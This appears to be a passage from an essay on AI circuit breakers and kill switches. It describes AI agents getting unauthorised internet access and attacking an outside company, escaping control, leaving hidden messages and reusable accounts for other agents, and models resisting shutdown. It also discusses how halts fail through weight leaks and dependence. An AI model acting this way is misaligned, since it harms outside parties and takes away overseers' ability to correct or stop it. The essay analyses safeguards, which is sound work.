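Both sides of the fire-alarm debate can also cite the summer's events. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue in June. OpenAI's public disclosure in July then acted as an alarm for others. Anthropic began its review two days later, and within weeks OpenAI had paused some of its training. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Grace was right that people can respond to a warning shot, but in this case they did so only after a break-in at another company.

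### When a halt can no longer stop the system

Halting an AI late helps least when it has already spread or people can no longer manage without it. In experiments, some models have resisted shutdown.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, and barred its researchers from using it. OpenAI could do this because it still controlled the model's weights. If someone else has a copy of a model, switching off the original doesn't stop the copy. None of Anthropic's models copied itself out during the incidents, but weights can also get out if someone steals them or a company publishes them.

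A halt that covers only the leading companies works only until others publish models with the same abilities. If freely downloadable models are eight months behind the best private ones, for example, halting a private model with a dangerous skill gives the world about eight months to prepare before a model with the same skill is on thousands of computers. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its escaped agents soon. In an interview that his office reproduces in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Representative Lieu said that his bill as written would not affect models with published weights. He called them "a difficult problem", since people can change a downloaded model in any way they like.

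Even a model with no copies can leave things behind. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Stopping the first agent's run would not have removed the messages, much as stopping the chain reaction at Fukushima did not remove the heat.

Dependence on AI could also defeat a breaker, but more slowly. When few people rely on a system, a false trip does little harm. As hospitals, banks and power companies build the system into their work, that harm grows, and so does the probability of danger needed to justify a halt. This probability is F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false trip and M is the harm from missing a real danger. If M is 100 units and F is one, officials should halt the system at a 1 per cent chance of danger. If F rises to 25, they should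 wait until the chance is 20 per cent, which may be too late. This can happen without anyone resisting the halt, because the officials would be weighing the harms correctly.

Defenders depend on AI too. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by its attacker and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It ran a Chinese model with published weights on its own computers because the safety filters on leading commercial models had blocked the work. If a breaker had shut down every AI system that weekend, Hugging Face would have lost its best tool for understanding the attack. If the breaker had shut down only the commercial models, the company's own copy would have kept working, but so would any copy an attacker held.

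Regularly practising work without a system can limit dependence on it. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from Google, where teams had come to assume that Chubby, an internal service that helps programs coordinate, would never fail. If Chubby had been too reliable in a given quarter, engineers deliberately switched it off for a while, which exposed any program that couldn't cope without it. A hospital could likewise spend an afternoon each quarter working without AI. Each session would cause some disruption, but it would keep F down and make a real halt easier to order.

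### What a breaker could still do

Breakers have their best chance if Christiano is right that weaker and clumsier versions of a dangerous AI will come first, because people will see smaller failures and can adjust the breakers' triggers. The events at OpenAI fit that pattern, since 44 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the first attack on an outside company. The pattern may not last, because a more capable AI might leave fewer signs or need less time.

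Large-scale computing is also hard to hide, as researchers at MIRI argue. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, agrees that this gives governments leverage, but warns that each improvement in methods makes uncontrolled computing power more useful. If better methods double what a chip can achieve every year, a hidden cluster 16 times too small to be dangerous today will be large enough in four years. A limit on unregistered chips would therefore have to keep falling. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views here, still favours "building the brakes" so that people can choose to stop.

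Default-off designs, such as the 14-day wait or a chip that needs regular permission to run, work without anyone having to detect the danger. They can interrupt a danger that nobody imagined if they interrupt everything on a schedule. But a scheduled halt doesn't show whether restarting is safe, so it helps most when the operators use it to look for problems. OpenAI, for example, could have used its July interruption to find out why agents were leaving each other messages.

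*Superintelligence 13*, Grace's guide to Bostrom's chapter on control, raises the more basic objection that tripwires only stall a superintelligence. They don't make it safe to use, and a less careful developer may build another one in the meantime. Grace compares tripwires to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for a better solution. Most circuit breakers likewise only buy time. For example, the stock exchange halts in March 2020 paused trading but did nothing to stop COVID-19.

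A breaker that works only on slower dangers can still be worth having. Suppose that three quarters of the risk comes from takeoffs slow enough for the breaker to act, and that it would stop four out of five of those. It would then prevent 60 per cent of the disasters, even if it were useless against the fastest takeoffs. But a company that trusts its breaker may also take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Here, taking two and a half times as much risk would cancel the whole benefit.
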